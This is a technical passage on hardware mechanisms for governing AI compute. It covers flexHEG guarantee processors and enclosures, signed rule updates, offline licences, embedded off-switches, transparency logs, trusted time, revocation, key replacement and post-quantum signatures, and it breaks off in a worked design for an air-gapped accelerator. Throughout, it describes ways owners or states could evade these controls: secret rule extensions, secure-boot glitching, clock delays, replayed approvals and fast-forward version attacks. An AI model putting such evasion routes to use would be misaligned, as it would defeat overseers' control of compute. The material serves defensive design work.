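Counting the operations behind a model is harder when many chips work together. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs another 1,000 and sends its result back. If each chip kept only a running total, A would add B's total of 3,000 to its own 2,000 and get 5,000. Petrie and Aarne therefore have the guarantee processors send a separate count for each chip along with the data, so that A counts its own 2,000 only once and gets the correct total of 3,000.

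The **enclosure** is meant to stop the owner from removing or rewiring the guarantee processor. A fine mesh of conductors surrounds the electronics, and cutting it changes its electrical properties. Other sensors detect lasers, radiation and sudden changes in voltage or temperature, and a battery keeps them running when the power is off. If any sensor detects tampering, the device erases its secret keys. It could also destroy the AI chip by applying too high a voltage, permanently altering thousands of tiny fuses, or igniting a reactive material on the chip's surface.

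The enclosure must let out up to 1,200 watts of heat from a single chip, so it needs cooling openings or pipes, which an attacker might try to exploit. Petrie and colleagues keep the tamper response separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger the response remotely.

### How a flexHEG device accepts new rules

Petrie and Aarne give short example code for the update check. The guarantee processor hashes the new firmware, which contains the rules, and counts the valid signatures from different authorised signers. It accepts the update if the count reaches a threshold. With five signers and a threshold of three, any three could change the rules. They could also change the list of signers or the threshold, so one successful update could give a different group permanent control.

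If installing updates were voluntary, owners who disliked a new rule could keep the old one. Petrie and colleagues therefore describe an option in which the guarantee processor blocks the chip unless it receives regular updates, for example every three months. Petrie and Aarne describe a similar scheme in which the chip needs a periodic licence that states the oldest permitted version. Neither scheme needs an internet connection, because someone could deliver the files by hand or send them through a data diode, a link that physically limits data to one direction.

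If updates are compulsory, a state could shut down everyone's chips by refusing to sign. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest requiring all the approving states to sign new rules but letting a smaller group, such as a majority, extend the current ones. They also describe a fallback in which an expired device can still run small workloads.

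The power to extend old rules can be abused in secret. Suppose states A, B and C have to approve new rules together, and any two of them can grant an extension:

1. All three sign a stricter version 8, to replace version 7 when it expires on 31 March.
2. A and B secretly sign an extension of version 7 until 30 June.
3. They install the extension in some of their data centres and version 8 in the others.
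4. C installs version 8 everywhere and believes that A and B have done the same.

The chips with the extension cannot find out that version 8 exists. Aarne and Petrie propose three remedies. Extensions could require more signatures, but that would make it easier for a few states to block them. Chips could report which version they are running, but a state could claim that some of its chips had been lost in transit. Each state could keep its signing key inside a flexHEG device that numbers everything it signs, which should prevent conflicting approvals. They leave the details of the last idea to further research.

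Aarne and Petrie do not list public logging among the remedies, although it fits the problem well. If chips accepted an extension only with proof of logging, A and B could still extend version 7, but C could see the extension in the log. Petrie and Aarne also note that a state may want to prove that it did *not* sign a particular update, which they think would probably require evidence from every device holding its key. With compulsory logging, the state could point to the log instead. It might still have signed an unlogged update in private, but no chip would accept that update.

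### Dalrymple's criteria

In his February 2025 talk *flexHEG*, Dalrymple (2025) listed the criteria a device must meet to be called a flexHEG. Some of them protect the authority that sets the rules. The device must be able to prevent certain computations even if its owner resists with a foreign government's help, and a physical attack must leave the chip useless.

Other criteria protect the owner. The device must never become a tool for covert surveillance, whatever updates it receives. It may restrict the owner's computations only under "transparently disclosed policies", and the authority must have no secret way to shut down the owner's work. The whole system must also function at an air-gapped site, or at one that data can enter but not leave.

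Dalrymple wants a quorum to approve new policies and any changes to the quorum itself. A single country or small group could then start the system and later share control without replacing the hardware. He also wants some updates to permanently rule out certain kinds of future policy, so that the authority can make binding promises. He suggests that policies might change as often as every ten minutes to respond to an emergency. That would require a data diode or something similar, since nobody could carry files to a site by hand that often. Logging need not prevent such frequent updates, since a log like Sigsum's can return a proof within seconds.

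The ban on secret levers comes closest to a logging requirement, but Dalrymple does not explain how a chip would verify that the authority had disclosed a policy. If a quorum signed a secret order to stop one owner's chips, the signatures would be valid and the chips would carry out the order. Chips could check for disclosure if each order had to include proof of logging. Dalrymple says policies need to be public only "to a certain extent", because some may contain confidential test data. The log could hold a hash of that data, but outsiders could not evaluate the data from its hash.

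Petrie and colleagues doubt that early devices could meet all these criteria. To rule out future surveillance, the designers would have to define terms such as "backdoor" precisely enough for a program to recognise one. They would also need a bottom layer of firmware that was correct from the start, because nobody could update it. Petrie and colleagues expect early devices to need occasional physical inspections, and therefore a register of who owns each device and where it is.

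### Offline licences and embedded off-switches

A simpler approach is to leave the rules off the chip and let someone outside decide how long it may run. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a system with three parts. A licence permits a certain amount of work, a meter on the chip measures how much work the chip has done, perhaps by counting clock cycles, and a throttle slows or stops the chip when the allowance runs out. Intel already sells a version of this idea, with licences that unlock certain functions of a processor.

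The chip accepts a licence only if the provider has signed it, it names that chip, and its number is higher than the last used licence's. These checks prevent an owner from forging licences, sharing them between chips or using one twice. They also suit an air-gapped site, because the provider already knows the chip's identity and the last number it issued and needs no data from the site.

An attacker might still disable the single circuit that checks the licence. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes spreading thousands of small "security blocks" across the chip instead. Each one controls a minor but essential function, such as sending data left or right. It works like this:

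1. When the chip is switched on, every block has an allowance of zero and refuses to perform its function.
2. Each block generates a random 128-bit number.
3. The owner sends these numbers to the authoriser, who signs a licence for each one.
4. The block checks the signature and increases its allowance.
5. The allowance falls with every operation, and the block stops when it reaches zero.

To unlock the chip illegally, an attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits beside them. Each block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would take up only about half a percent of an Nvidia H100 chip.

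Security staff at air-gapped sites may object to this design because the random numbers have to leave the building, and encrypted stolen data looks just like random numbers. Petrie estimates about 10 kB of outgoing data, apparently per chip. At that rate, a site with 10,000 chips would send out about 100 MB each time it renewed its licences. People could carry the numbers out and the licences back on storage devices, and Petrie suggests licences that last for days to allow time for such problems. But every allowance returns to zero when the power goes off, so a power cut would stop all the chips until someone brought back new licences.

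Petrie also sketches a block that combines its identity with a counter instead of generating a random number. The authoriser could probably predict these values, in which case much less data would have to leave the site.

Petrie's main design builds the authoriser's public key permanently into the circuit and uses elliptic-curve signatures. Chrome's plan to reject P-256 certificate authorities shows how quickly confidence in a widely used curve can change. Petrie recommends mixing several kinds of block on each chip, including some that resist quantum computers and, ideally, some that use no cryptography.

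### Signed, but not publicly logged

| Proposal | What has to be in order before the chip accepts something new | Is proof of public logging required? |
|---|---|---|
| Proof-carrying code (Tegmark and Omohundro) | A valid proof for each program; a procedure such as a vote for new rules | No |
| Guaranteed safe AI (Dalrymple and colleagues) | The definition does not cover how a chip receives a specification | The definition does not mention it |
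| flexHEG update check (Petrie and Aarne) | Signatures from enough authorised signers | No |
| flexHEG rules between states (Aarne and Petrie) | Signatures from all approvers, or from a smaller group for an extension | No |
| Criteria for flexHEG (Dalrymple) | Approval by a quorum, under disclosed policies | Disclosure is required, but no log |
| Offline licensing (O'Gara and colleagues) | The provider's signature, the chip's identity and a new licence number | No |
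| Embedded off-switches (Petrie) | A signature on each block's number | No |

Some of the proposals use public or shared records for other purposes. Tegmark and Omohundro compare their rule-enforcing hardware to the "smart contracts" on blockchains, a kind of shared public record. Petrie suggests his security blocks could keep a log of what a chip has computed, but not of who authorised it.

Petrie and Aarne's scheme for counting operations comes closest to requiring proof of public logging. An owner could get around a limit on training by stopping early, then feeding the half-trained model into a "new" run as if it were ordinary data. To slow this down, the guarantee processor could accept large amounts of outside data only if its hash had appeared months earlier in an auditor's records or on a public blockchain. A device that can check the age of a blockchain entry could probably also check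 an inclusion proof for its own rules, but Petrie and Aarne do not suggest this.

The designers of flexHEG may have felt less need for a log because their design relies on signatures from rival states, which are unlikely to conspire. But the secret extension shows that a smaller group could still deceive the rest. A public log would also protect people with no signing key, such as chip owners and citizens of smaller countries.

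To show that his random numbers will not repeat, Petrie assumes a million chips with 1,000 blocks each and two licences per block per day. At that rate, logging every licence would mean logging two billion a day, each valid for only one block. Logging the authoriser's general decisions, or one hash for a large batch of licences, would be more practical, but the blocks would then need additional circuits to check that each licence is connected to a log entry.

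### Doubts about security, and what exists so far

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, reviewed the research and interviewed 18 experts. They consider security features built into AI chips promising but warn of "severe security challenges", including suppliers that one side does not trust. They add that chips that turn out to be insecure may have to be replaced. They expect that states could get around both built-in features and separate monitoring devices until research advances substantially. Whistleblower programmes and staff interviews need much less preparation, but their effectiveness is uncertain.

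Petrie and Aarne are similarly cautious about their own design. They believe that a nation state could probably break into the best existing enclosures, and cannot say how much this would cost per device. They also describe an attack on secure boot, the check that a chip makes on its firmware's signature when it starts. An attacker who disturbs the power supply at exactly the right moment can make an unprotected chip accept a false signature. A chip that also checked for public logging could fail in the same way, since the attacker would only need to disrupt one more comparison. Petrie's thousands of circuit blocks partly address this problem, because the attacker would have to disrupt them all at once.

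Several of the necessary parts already exist. In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne reported that IBM and a company called Private Machines were selling four tamper-responding security devices with the highest rating under FIPS 140, a standard for cryptographic hardware. Nvidia's confidential computing, which Apple now relies on in Google's data centres, can help show which software a chip is running. But Petrie and Aarne point out that this kind of technology does not stop an owner from running other software without the rules. Their report also mentions an early flexHEG prototype, which measures a chip's power use and is still far from enforcing signed rules.

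Ammann and Dalrymple, in *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, call for a three-year programme costing about $30 million to produce a mature prototype. They doubt companies would build one in time on their own, because no single firm has the right combination of skills and incentives. Their list of components includes a secure way to update the firmware, but no public log.

Putting the design into new AI chips would take longer. Petrie and Aarne estimate one to four years to add it to all leading chip models, and another 2.7 to 3.9 years for older chips to stop being useful for the most advanced AI development. If manufacturers started in January 2027, the change would be complete between late 2030 and late 2034. Adding flexHEG parts to existing chips could take two to four years if it proved straightforward, but an owner could disconnect those parts more easily.

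## What a disconnected device cannot know: time, withdrawals and replaced keys

Chips that enforce signed rules could stay in service for years, some at sites with no network connection. Requiring proof of public logging would make it hard to give such a chip a secret rule, but would not prevent someone from giving it an old one. Entries are never removed from the log, so a rule's inclusion proof remains valid even after the signing authority withdraws the rule.

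Suppose an authority logs version 3 of a safety specification in January, as entry 5,000. In June it discovers that version 3 permits something dangerous. It cannot delete the entry, so it adds entry 5,900, which withdraws the approval. In December the operator of an offline accelerator loads version 3 with January's proof bundle, and every check passes. Requiring a newer checkpoint would not help by itself, because the December tree also contains entry 5,000.

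### Logged, still approved, or newest

| Question | Evidence needed | How long the answer holds |
|---|---|---|
| Was it logged? | An inclusion proof and a cosigned checkpoint | Permanently |
| Is it still approved? | Evidence that the log contains no withdrawal | Until someone adds one |
| Is it the newest version? | Evidence that the log contains no later version | Until someone adds one |

The newest version may not be the only approved one, or may not be approved at all. An authority might support versions 3 and 4 side by side, or withdraw version 4 because of a flaw and send everyone back to version 3. A counter that blocks older versions, like the one in ArmoredWitness, would then block version 3 unless the authority reissued it under a higher number.

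In an ordinary log, a short proof can show that an entry is present, but not that one is absent. To rule out a withdrawal, the chip needs either every entry added since the approval or a report from somebody who has read them. Even then, this check covers the log only up to the latest checkpoint the chip has received, which may be months old.

*Transparency Log Checkpoints* requires three lines in every checkpoint, none of which includes a date. Witnesses supply the date in their cosignatures. Under *Transparency Log Cosignatures*, a dated cosignature means that the checkpoint's tree was the largest the witness had seen for that log at that time. With the newer signature scheme, a witness that makes no such claim may set the date to zero, so a device that judges freshness by cosignatures must reject any dated zero.

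A chip with no clock can use the dates on the witnesses' cosignatures as a lower limit on today's date. If the witnesses are honest and their cosignatures date from 1 March 2027, today cannot be earlier than that. A dishonest witness could write 2040 and make everything on the chip look expired. To tolerate one dishonest witness, the chip should use the second-latest date in the bundle, because at least two witnesses claim that date or a later one, and one of them must be honest. The limit does not rise until somebody brings the chip a newer bundle.

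### Protected clocks

A clock inside the chip could measure the time since the last bundle, but it would have to resist tampering by the chip's owner. Most published work on this problem concerns enclaves, which are isolated parts of a processor that the computer's operating system cannot read or alter.

Intel once offered such a service for its SGX enclaves. An enclave on an offline machine could measure the seconds since an earlier reading, and *SvTPM* (2019) explains that the result could be trusted as long as a random number supplied with it had not changed. *An Open-source Implementation and Security Analysis of Triad's TEE Trusted Time Protocol* (Bettinger, Ben Mokhtar and Simonet-Boulogne, 2025) reports that Intel deprecated the function in 2020. Newer technologies from Intel and AMD protect a processor's tick counter even from the software that manages its virtual machines. But a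 counter measures only duration, so the device still needs a trustworthy starting date. *SoK* (2025), a survey of digital clocks, criticises enclave timing services for lacking a secure way to synchronise with outside time.

*On Securing the Software Development Lifecycle in IoT RISC-V Trusted Execution Environments* (Wilde, Briongos and colleagues, 2026) presents Keyfort, a toolkit for enclaves on processors with the open RISC-V design. Keyfort reserves the clock register for a small piece of trusted firmware, so the operating system cannot set the time. The trusted-time part takes only about 50 lines of code. This clock suits a car feature that the maker bills by the hour, but the register counts ticks since the last restart and does not contain a date. An owner could reset it to zero by switching the device off and on.

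Keyfort already stores the latest software versions in replay-protected memory, where they survive a restart. A designer could save the elapsed time there too. The chip would then count the hours it runs but not the hours it is off. That may be enough for an AI accelerator, since a chip that is off does no work. A limit on operating hours therefore caps how much work it can do under an old approval. Wilde and colleagues assume that nobody can compromise the firmware or the hardware, which is a strong assumption if the owner is a state with a laboratory.

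Bettinger and colleagues show that an attacker can distort a clock by delaying encrypted messages that the attacker cannot read or alter. They tested Triad, a protocol in which several enclaves keep time together with help from an outside time server. To measure the speed of its own counter, an enclave requests one immediate reply from the server and another after a one-second wait, then compares the two. The attacker delayed the slower replies by a further tenth of a second. The enclave therefore counted 1.1 seconds as one, and its clock lost 91 milliseconds every second.

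Delaying the immediate replies instead made the clock run fast. The honest enclaves' clocks then jumped forward too, because Triad's enclaves adopt a later time when another enclave reports it. A signature on a time message shows who sent the message but not how long it took to arrive, and a courier can delay a message far longer than a network can.

Another approach takes the time from a TPM, a security chip in many computers, but an owner can configure its clock to run up to 32.5% fast or slow. The consequences for an approval that should lapse after 90 days would be:

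| Clock in the chip | Real time before the approval lapses |
|---|---|
| Accurate | 90 days |
| Slowed as in the attack on Triad | 99 days |
| TPM clock slowed by 32.5% | 133 days |
| Counter of operating hours, with the chip on for 8 hours a day | 270 days |
| Counter that starts from zero at every restart | No limit |

A true calendar clock needs a battery. The proposed flexHEG enclosure has one for its tamper sensors, which could also power a clock. NCC Group's *Time as an attack surface* warns that the cheap oscillators in many devices are vulnerable to environmental conditions and physical manipulation. If the battery fails, the chip should treat the date as unknown instead of continuing from the last reading.

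### A random challenge

A chip can check that a message is recent without knowing the date:

1. It generates a random number and notes the reading on its tick counter.
2. A courier takes the number out of the site.
3. The authority, or a quorum of witnesses, signs the number together with the latest checkpoint and a list of withdrawals.
4. The answer comes back by courier or through a one-way link, and the chip checks the signatures, the number and its counter.

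If the counter shows that 96 hours have passed since the chip issued a challenge, the answer is at most 96 hours old, because nobody could have signed the challenge before it existed. The method still needs a counter that the owner cannot slow down, and the chip must discard any unanswered challenge when it restarts. Challenges must also be unpredictable, because an owner who could guess next year's challenge could obtain the answer now and keep it until then.

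*Roughtime* (Ladd and Dansarie, 2026) describes a protocol that aims to give a secure approximate date even to clients that start with no estimate of the time, and to let them report servers that contradict one another. The IESG, which approves internet standards, has accepted the protocol for publication as experimental. It would give the chip a date, but the chip would still need a separate source of information about withdrawals.

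A link that only carries data into a site cannot carry the challenge out. The authority could send a continuous stream of dated statements through it, but an operator could record the stream and play it to the chip 30 days late. The dates would still advance at the right speed. A counter that had run without interruption would show when the delay began, but not if the operator introduced the delay while the chip was off. A satellite receiver would not easily solve the problem either. Uptane, a standard for secure vehicle updates, advises against using civilian GPS as a source of secure time because false signals are common.

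Security staff may object to the chips' random challenges leaving the building, as they might with Petrie's off-switches. A site with 10,000 chips could send out less data by hashing all the challenges into one Merkle tree and sending only the 32-byte root. Each chip would then need 14 hashes to connect its own challenge to the signed answer.

### Expiry dates

An authority can set an expiration date on every approval instead of answering individual challenges. The Update Framework (TUF), which Sigstore uses to distribute its trusted root, works this way. TUF's *Security* states the principle as "Trust should expire if it is not renewed."

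Every signed file in The Update Framework (TUF) has an expiry date. The timestamp file, which identifies the current list of all the other files, expires soonest. TUF's *Roles and metadata* explains that a server re-signs this file frequently, so a client soon notices if someone is withholding updates (a "freeze attack"). The client compares the expiry date with its own clock and stops the update if the date has passed.

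The root file, which lists the trusted keys, stays valid much longer because its signers keep their keys offline and rarely use them. An attacker can therefore withhold a new root file and leave a client with the old keys for a long time. A draft change to the specification by The Update Framework (2026) would have operators replace the timestamp keys whenever they issue a new root file. A client with the old root could not verify new timestamp files, and its last valid one would soon expire, so the client would quickly detect the problem.

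Approvals that expire so quickly do not suit an isolated site. If a courier comes once a month, an approval has to last longer than a month, and perhaps 70 days to allow for a missed visit. The operator could then keep using a specification for up to 70 days after it is withdrawn.

Expiry dates also give attackers a reason to tamper with a device's clock. In Uptane, which adapts TUF for vehicles, a clock that is too far ahead makes valid files look expired, so the vehicle cannot update, and a clock that is behind lets an attacker present old files as current. Someone who steals a time server's key can cause either error, although a vehicle's control units refuse any time earlier than the last one signed with the same key.

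Refusing to turn the clock back creates a problem if a thief has set the date to 2040, because the device will then reject the correct date. Uptane's control units therefore reset the clock to a minimal value when they receive a new key for the time source.

### Delivering withdrawals

An expiry date makes a chip require a renewal, but the chip still has no record of what the authority has withdrawn in the meantime. Each update can include the withdrawals, but this works only if the person who prepares the files cannot leave any out.

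For a small log, the update could contain every entry since the chip's last checkpoint. The chip would add these entries to the tree, which requires only a few stored hashes, and compare the resulting root with the new root. If entry 5,900 were missing, the roots would differ and the chip would reject the update. At 1 kB per entry, the 900 entries between January's approval and June's withdrawal would total less than 1 MB.

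For a larger log, the authority could sign a complete list of withdrawals and require each new approval to include the list's hash. The chip would have less to read, but it would rely on the authority to keep the list complete. Monitors could expose omissions by comparing the list with the log.

Neither method works if the operator installs nothing, and an operator who prefers version 3 can leave the memory stick unused. The withdrawals then take effect only when the operator wants something new from the authority, such as permission for a larger workload, or when the old approval expires. The chip must also store the withdrawals in memory that the operator cannot restore to an earlier state.

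### Failing open or failing closed

The Update Framework lets each program handle a failed check in its own way. For an AI chip, refusing a new specification that lacks proof of logging is the easier choice, because the owner can keep using the old one. Stopping the chip because the evidence for its current specification is out of date disrupts the owner's work much more.

Chrome and Apple devices stop requiring proof of logging when their log lists are out of date, because their users would otherwise lose access to websites. This is reasonable when the user and the maker both want the check to work and the attacker is usually an outsider.

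An AI accelerator's rules may be meant to restrain its operator. If the chip dropped its rules after 90 days without fresh evidence, the operator could escape them by turning away the courier who brings it. If the chip instead kept the last accepted rules indefinitely, the operator would gain nothing by staying offline unless they knew of a flaw in those rules that the authority had since corrected. The operator always has a reason to seek a renewal only if the chip eventually stops or slows down without one.

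The case against failing closed is that whoever controls the renewals can stop the hardware by withholding a signature, without needing a secret command. Renewals could stop because of a political dispute, a court order, bankruptcy or a lost key, and the affected chips might be running a hospital's systems. A public log offers limited help because it doesn't record an authority's refusals to sign.

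The power to refuse signatures could be very concentrated. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites estimates that the United States has about three-quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance and China about 15%. Gomes argues that restricting access to AI models without offering governed alternatives deepens other countries' dependence and moves activity to places with less oversight. He favours rules built into chips, including flexHEG, under an international institution. But his argument also counts against a chip that stops whenever one foreign government withholds a signature, because its owners would have good reason to look for chips without the restriction.

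The form of the renewal affects how selectively an authority can use this power. If it publishes one dated renewal for all chips, any site can get a copy from anyone, and the authority cannot stop one owner without stopping them all. A missing renewal would also be obvious to the public. Answers to random challenges are better evidence of freshness, but they are specific to a chip or site, so the authority can quietly refuse one owner. Letting any of several independent groups answer would reduce that danger.

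Failing closed is hard to avoid for a chip meant to restrain its operator, so the chip should have a long, predictable deadline and more than one source of renewals. It must also be able to recover after the deadline passes. TUF requires that a failed update not leave a client unable to update later, so an expired chip should refuse other work but continue to check renewals.

### Replacing keys

The keys that sign approvals and renewals will also need replacing during a chip's life. In TUF, the old keys are used to sign the file that lists the new ones. A client that holds root file 4 accepts file 5 only if it is signed with enough of the keys in each file. If file 4 requires two signatures and file 5 requires three, file 5 must be signed with at least two of the keys in file 4 and at least three of the keys in file 5.

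A chip that went into storage when file 4 was current needs files 5 to 8 before it can accept file 9, so someone has to keep them and include them in the bundle. Under TUF, a client checks the expiry date of only the last file, so it can catch up after several years.

Sigstore's *Why does it need to be so TUF?* recommends keeping several root keys in different places, so that if one is lost, the remaining holders can sign a new root file that replaces it. The client must still be able to read that file. Sigstore once announced a root file that versions of Cosign before 2.2.0 would be unable to load because it followed a newer version of the TUF specification, even though it made no functional changes.

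Very simple devices may be unable to follow such a chain. Uptane lets a vehicle's weakest control units check a single signature and skip the root file, but warns that they then have "no truly secure way to invalidate a signing key". Small circuits with a permanent key, like those in Petrie's main design, have the same limitation.

A maker can also put spare public keys in the chip at manufacture and lock the matching secret keys away. If a thief steals the main secret key, the holder of a spare signs a message that cancels the main key. This does not require an unbroken chain of signatures, but it works only if the spare secret keys stay safe for the life of the hardware. They will not if they are kept in the same vault as the main one. An offline chip keeps accepting the stolen key until somebody delivers the message.

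If a thief has fewer root keys than are needed to sign a new root file, TUF can recover through an ordinary key change. A thief with enough keys can sign a root file that removes the rightful owners, and the chip cannot tell which new root file is genuine. TUF then calls for new keys to be delivered through a separate channel, but describes safe recovery as "nearly impossible" because the attacker may already have installed malicious software. For a sealed accelerator, the separate channel would probably be a technician's visit or a replacement chip.

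Stolen keys can do damage that lasts after the keys are replaced. In what TUF calls a fast-forward attack, a thief signs a file with an enormous version number, and clients then reject every genuine update as too old. TUF clients recover by deleting their stored timestamp and snapshot files when the relevant keys change. A hardware counter that can only rise would not allow this recovery. A chip designer could start a new counter for each set of keys, so that a thief could exhaust only the current one.

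### Replacing signature schemes

Replacing a key does not help if the mathematics behind the signature scheme fails. The shared log specifications are already moving from Ed25519 to the quantum-resistant ML-DSA-44. *Transparency Log Cosignatures* explains that ML-DSA-44 has some margin above the common 128-bit security level, and *Transparency Log Checkpoints* now also recommends it for the log's own signature.

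The change increases the size of a checkpoint's signatures, one from the log and three cosignatures, from 256 bytes to 9,680. The public keys of one log and five witnesses grow from 192 bytes to 7,872. An AI accelerator can easily store that much, but it would be difficult for a circuit of 40,000 transistors.

In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their researchers, while testing unreleased AI models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The companies wrote that the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards body. ML-DSA is one of those standards.

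The companies did not name the affected algorithms or publish their methods, so the statement does not show whether Ed25519 is affected. They now plan to move their own systems to the new standards by the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now. Three days earlier, Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026) recorded support from eight large technology companies for the US government's call to speed up the change.

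A chip in a warehouse cannot respond to such news. If it can verify only Ed25519 signatures, it needs new verification code as well as a new key, and it will check the signature on that code with Ed25519. Once someone can forge those signatures, the chip cannot tell genuine replacement code from a forgery. The new scheme therefore has to be in the chip before the old one fails. The chip should require valid signatures under both schemes, because if it accepts either one alone, an attacker only has to break the weaker scheme.

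Newer schemes can fail too. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* reported an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, though no production system was affected. A chip that relies on ML-DSA for its everyday checks should therefore have a spare key under a scheme with a different mathematical basis. Hash-based signatures are a good candidate because they depend only on the security of a hash function, which the log already requires.

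## A worked design for an air-gapped AI accelerator

Most of the mechanisms described so far could work together in an AI accelerator that has no network connection. The design below is new and has not been deployed. It combines an offline proof bundle, a quorum of witnesses and a version counter with a waiting period, which Sigstore, Sigsum and ArmoredWitness do not have. The number of witnesses and the length of the wait are illustrative.

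The accelerator runs a program only if a proof checker confirms that the program satisfies a formal specification, as Tegmark and Omohundro propose. The signing authority can issue replacements for both the specification and the checker, and the design covers how the chip decides whether to accept them. The design assumes that the owner cannot rewire the chip or alter its protected memory.

### What the chip holds

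The maker permanently installs:

- the authority's approval key, for verifying signatures on new specifications and checkers;
- the authority's cancellation key, for verifying objections to them;
- the log's name and key;
- the names and keys of five witnesses;
- the rules, which require cosignatures from three witnesses and a wait of 14 days;
- the program that carries out the checks.

The chip also stores records that change with each update: the highest version and last checkpoint it has accepted, and the hashes of the current specification and checker. At every start, it rehashes both files and compares the results with the stored hashes. The maker loads a first specification, checker and checkpoint at the factory, so the chip never has to start from an empty log as a new Go client does.

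The replaceable checker has to run in isolation, with "valid" or "invalid" as its only output. If it could write to the protected memory, a single bad checker could replace the keys and reset the version number.

All five witnesses are mirrors, because an ordinary witness never reads the entries. According to *Transparency Log Mirrors*, a mirror's cosignature also states that the mirror has stored the log's contents and made them accessible. An organisation that offers both services must run them under different names, and the chip's maker has to install the mirror's name and key. If it installed the ordinary witness's instead, the chip would accept cosignatures that don't state that the contents were stored and made accessible.

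### What arrives on the memory stick

A courier brings a bundle with these parts:

- the specification and the checker;
- a manifest, which is a short text signed by the authority;
- the manifest's entry number in the log, and an inclusion proof;
- a checkpoint, with the log's signature and three cosignatures;
- a consistency proof from the checkpoint stored in the chip.

The manifest for version 7 might look like this, with real hashes in place of the words in brackets:

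```
model          AX-2
version        7
specification  (SHA-256 hash)
checker        (SHA-256 hash)
```

One manifest covers both files because they have to match. If the authority signed them separately, an operator could combine a strict new specification with an old checker that has a known flaw.

The log entry consists of the manifest and the authority's signature. NIST's *Module-Lattice-Based Digital Signature Standard* (2024) notes that such a signature can be used as evidence to show a third party who signed. The authority could disown a logged manifest only by claiming that someone had stolen its key.

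Monitors also need the two files, so the authority should put them in the log. The mirror protocol encodes each entry's length in two bytes, which limits an entry to 65,535 bytes. A checker of a few hundred lines would fit in one entry, and the authority could split a long specification across several. Monitors should object to any manifest whose files they cannot find.

### The acceptance algorithm

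The chip first copies the whole bundle into its own memory. A rigged memory stick could otherwise supply one file for the checks and a different one afterwards. The chip then works through these steps and stops at the first failure:

1. **Format.** It refuses a bundle with a missing part, a key or signature of the wrong length, or a checkpoint with more than the three standard lines.
2. **Files.** It hashes the specification and the checker, and compares the results with the two hashes in the manifest. The manifest must also name this model of chip.
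3. **Approval.** It verifies the authority's signature on the manifest.
4. **Version.** The version number must be higher than the stored one, but by no more than 1,000.
5. **Inclusion.** It builds the log entry from this manifest and signature, then uses the inclusion proof to compute the root. The result must match the root in the checkpoint.
6. **Signatures on the checkpoint.** It verifies the log's signature and cosignatures from three different witnesses on its list.
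7. **Growth.** The checkpoint must be at least as large as the stored one, and the consistency proof must connect the two.

If a step fails, the chip keeps its current specification and checker. If every step succeeds, it saves the new hashes, version number and checkpoint in one indivisible operation, so a power cut cannot leave a new specification with an old version number.

Steps 2 and 5 ensure that the logged entry names exactly these two files. The chip builds the entry from the manifest it has just compared with the files, and the bundle contains no separate entry that an attacker could swap. The Cosign flaw described earlier was the lack of an equivalent comparison.

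The length checks matter because NIST warns that omitting them may weaken the signature scheme. Extra lines in a checkpoint are risky because *Transparency Log Cosignatures* excludes them from the text that newer cosignatures cover, so an attacker could change them freely. The limit of 1,000 in step 4 stops a thief from using up all the version numbers with one forged manifest.

When the authority signs in step 3, NIST's standard also lets it include a label of up to 255 bytes. If the chip requires a label reserved for manifests, nobody can present something the authority signed for another purpose as an approval.

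### The size of the proof

For a log of 1,048,576 entries (2^20), an inclusion proof contains 20 hashes of 32 bytes each. *Edwards-Curve Digital Signature Algorithm (EdDSA)* (Josefsson and Liusvaara, 2017) gives the size of an Ed25519 signature as 64 bytes, and NIST's standard for ML-DSA-44 gives the size of an ML-DSA-44 signature as 2,420 bytes.

| Part | Ed25519 | ML-DSA-44 |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion proof | 640 bytes | 640 bytes |
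| Authority's signature | 64 | 2,420 |
| Log's signature | 64 | 2,420 |
| Three cosignatures | 192 | 7,260 |
| Total | 960 bytes | 12,740 bytes |

Each cosignature also has an eight-byte date, and the text of a checkpoint is roughly 80 bytes. A consistency proof adds at most 21 hashes, or 672 bytes. The shared log formats write signatures as text, which makes them about a third longer. *CBOR Object Signing and Encryption (COSE) Receipts*, by Steele, Birkholz and colleagues, defines a more compact binary encoding for the proofs.

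The chip's eight public keys take up 256 bytes with Ed25519 and 10,496 with ML-DSA-44. A chip with little permanent memory could store a single 32-byte hash of all eight keys and receive the keys in each bundle.

Ed25519 saves space, but it is now a poor choice for a chip with fixed keys. In 2017 Josefsson and Liusvaara wrote that it was "perfectly safe" under reasonable projections of what ordinary computers could do. On 2 December 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA) called for faster migration. *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (Valsorda, 2026) then concluded that 256-bit elliptic curves, including Ed25519, are "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". Valsorda based this on the list of algorithms that the NSA told operators to look for in their systems, which includes Ed25519 and P-256 but not RSA.

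Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less sure. Earlier NSA guidance already specified P-384 and large RSA keys, so he would have expected the advisory to include them with or without a new attack. The public wording does not settle the question, but a designer starting now has no good reason to commit a decade of hardware to Ed25519.

Both writers favour moving to post-quantum schemes, and Valsorda sees no sign of new concern about ML-DSA. A chip for US national security systems would need the largest version, ML-DSA-87, whose signatures are 4,627 bytes. That would bring the total in the table to 23,775 bytes, which is still tiny for an AI accelerator.

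The fixed keys remain a weakness. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, writes that the measure of readiness is now "agility, not faith in any single algorithm". This chip has almost no agility unless the maker adds spare keys under a second scheme, as suggested earlier.

### A 14-day waiting period

In the design so far, the chip would accept a manifest that had been in the log for only ten seconds. Monitors might not read it until the next morning, after the chip had started using the new specification. A waiting period gives them time to object before the chip uses it.

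The chip has no clock that it can rely on, so it uses the dates on the cosignatures. The bundle now needs two checkpoints, one from soon after the authority logged the manifest and one from at least 14 days later. Step 5 uses the first checkpoint. Step 7 compares the stored checkpoint with the second. Three more steps follow before the chip saves anything:

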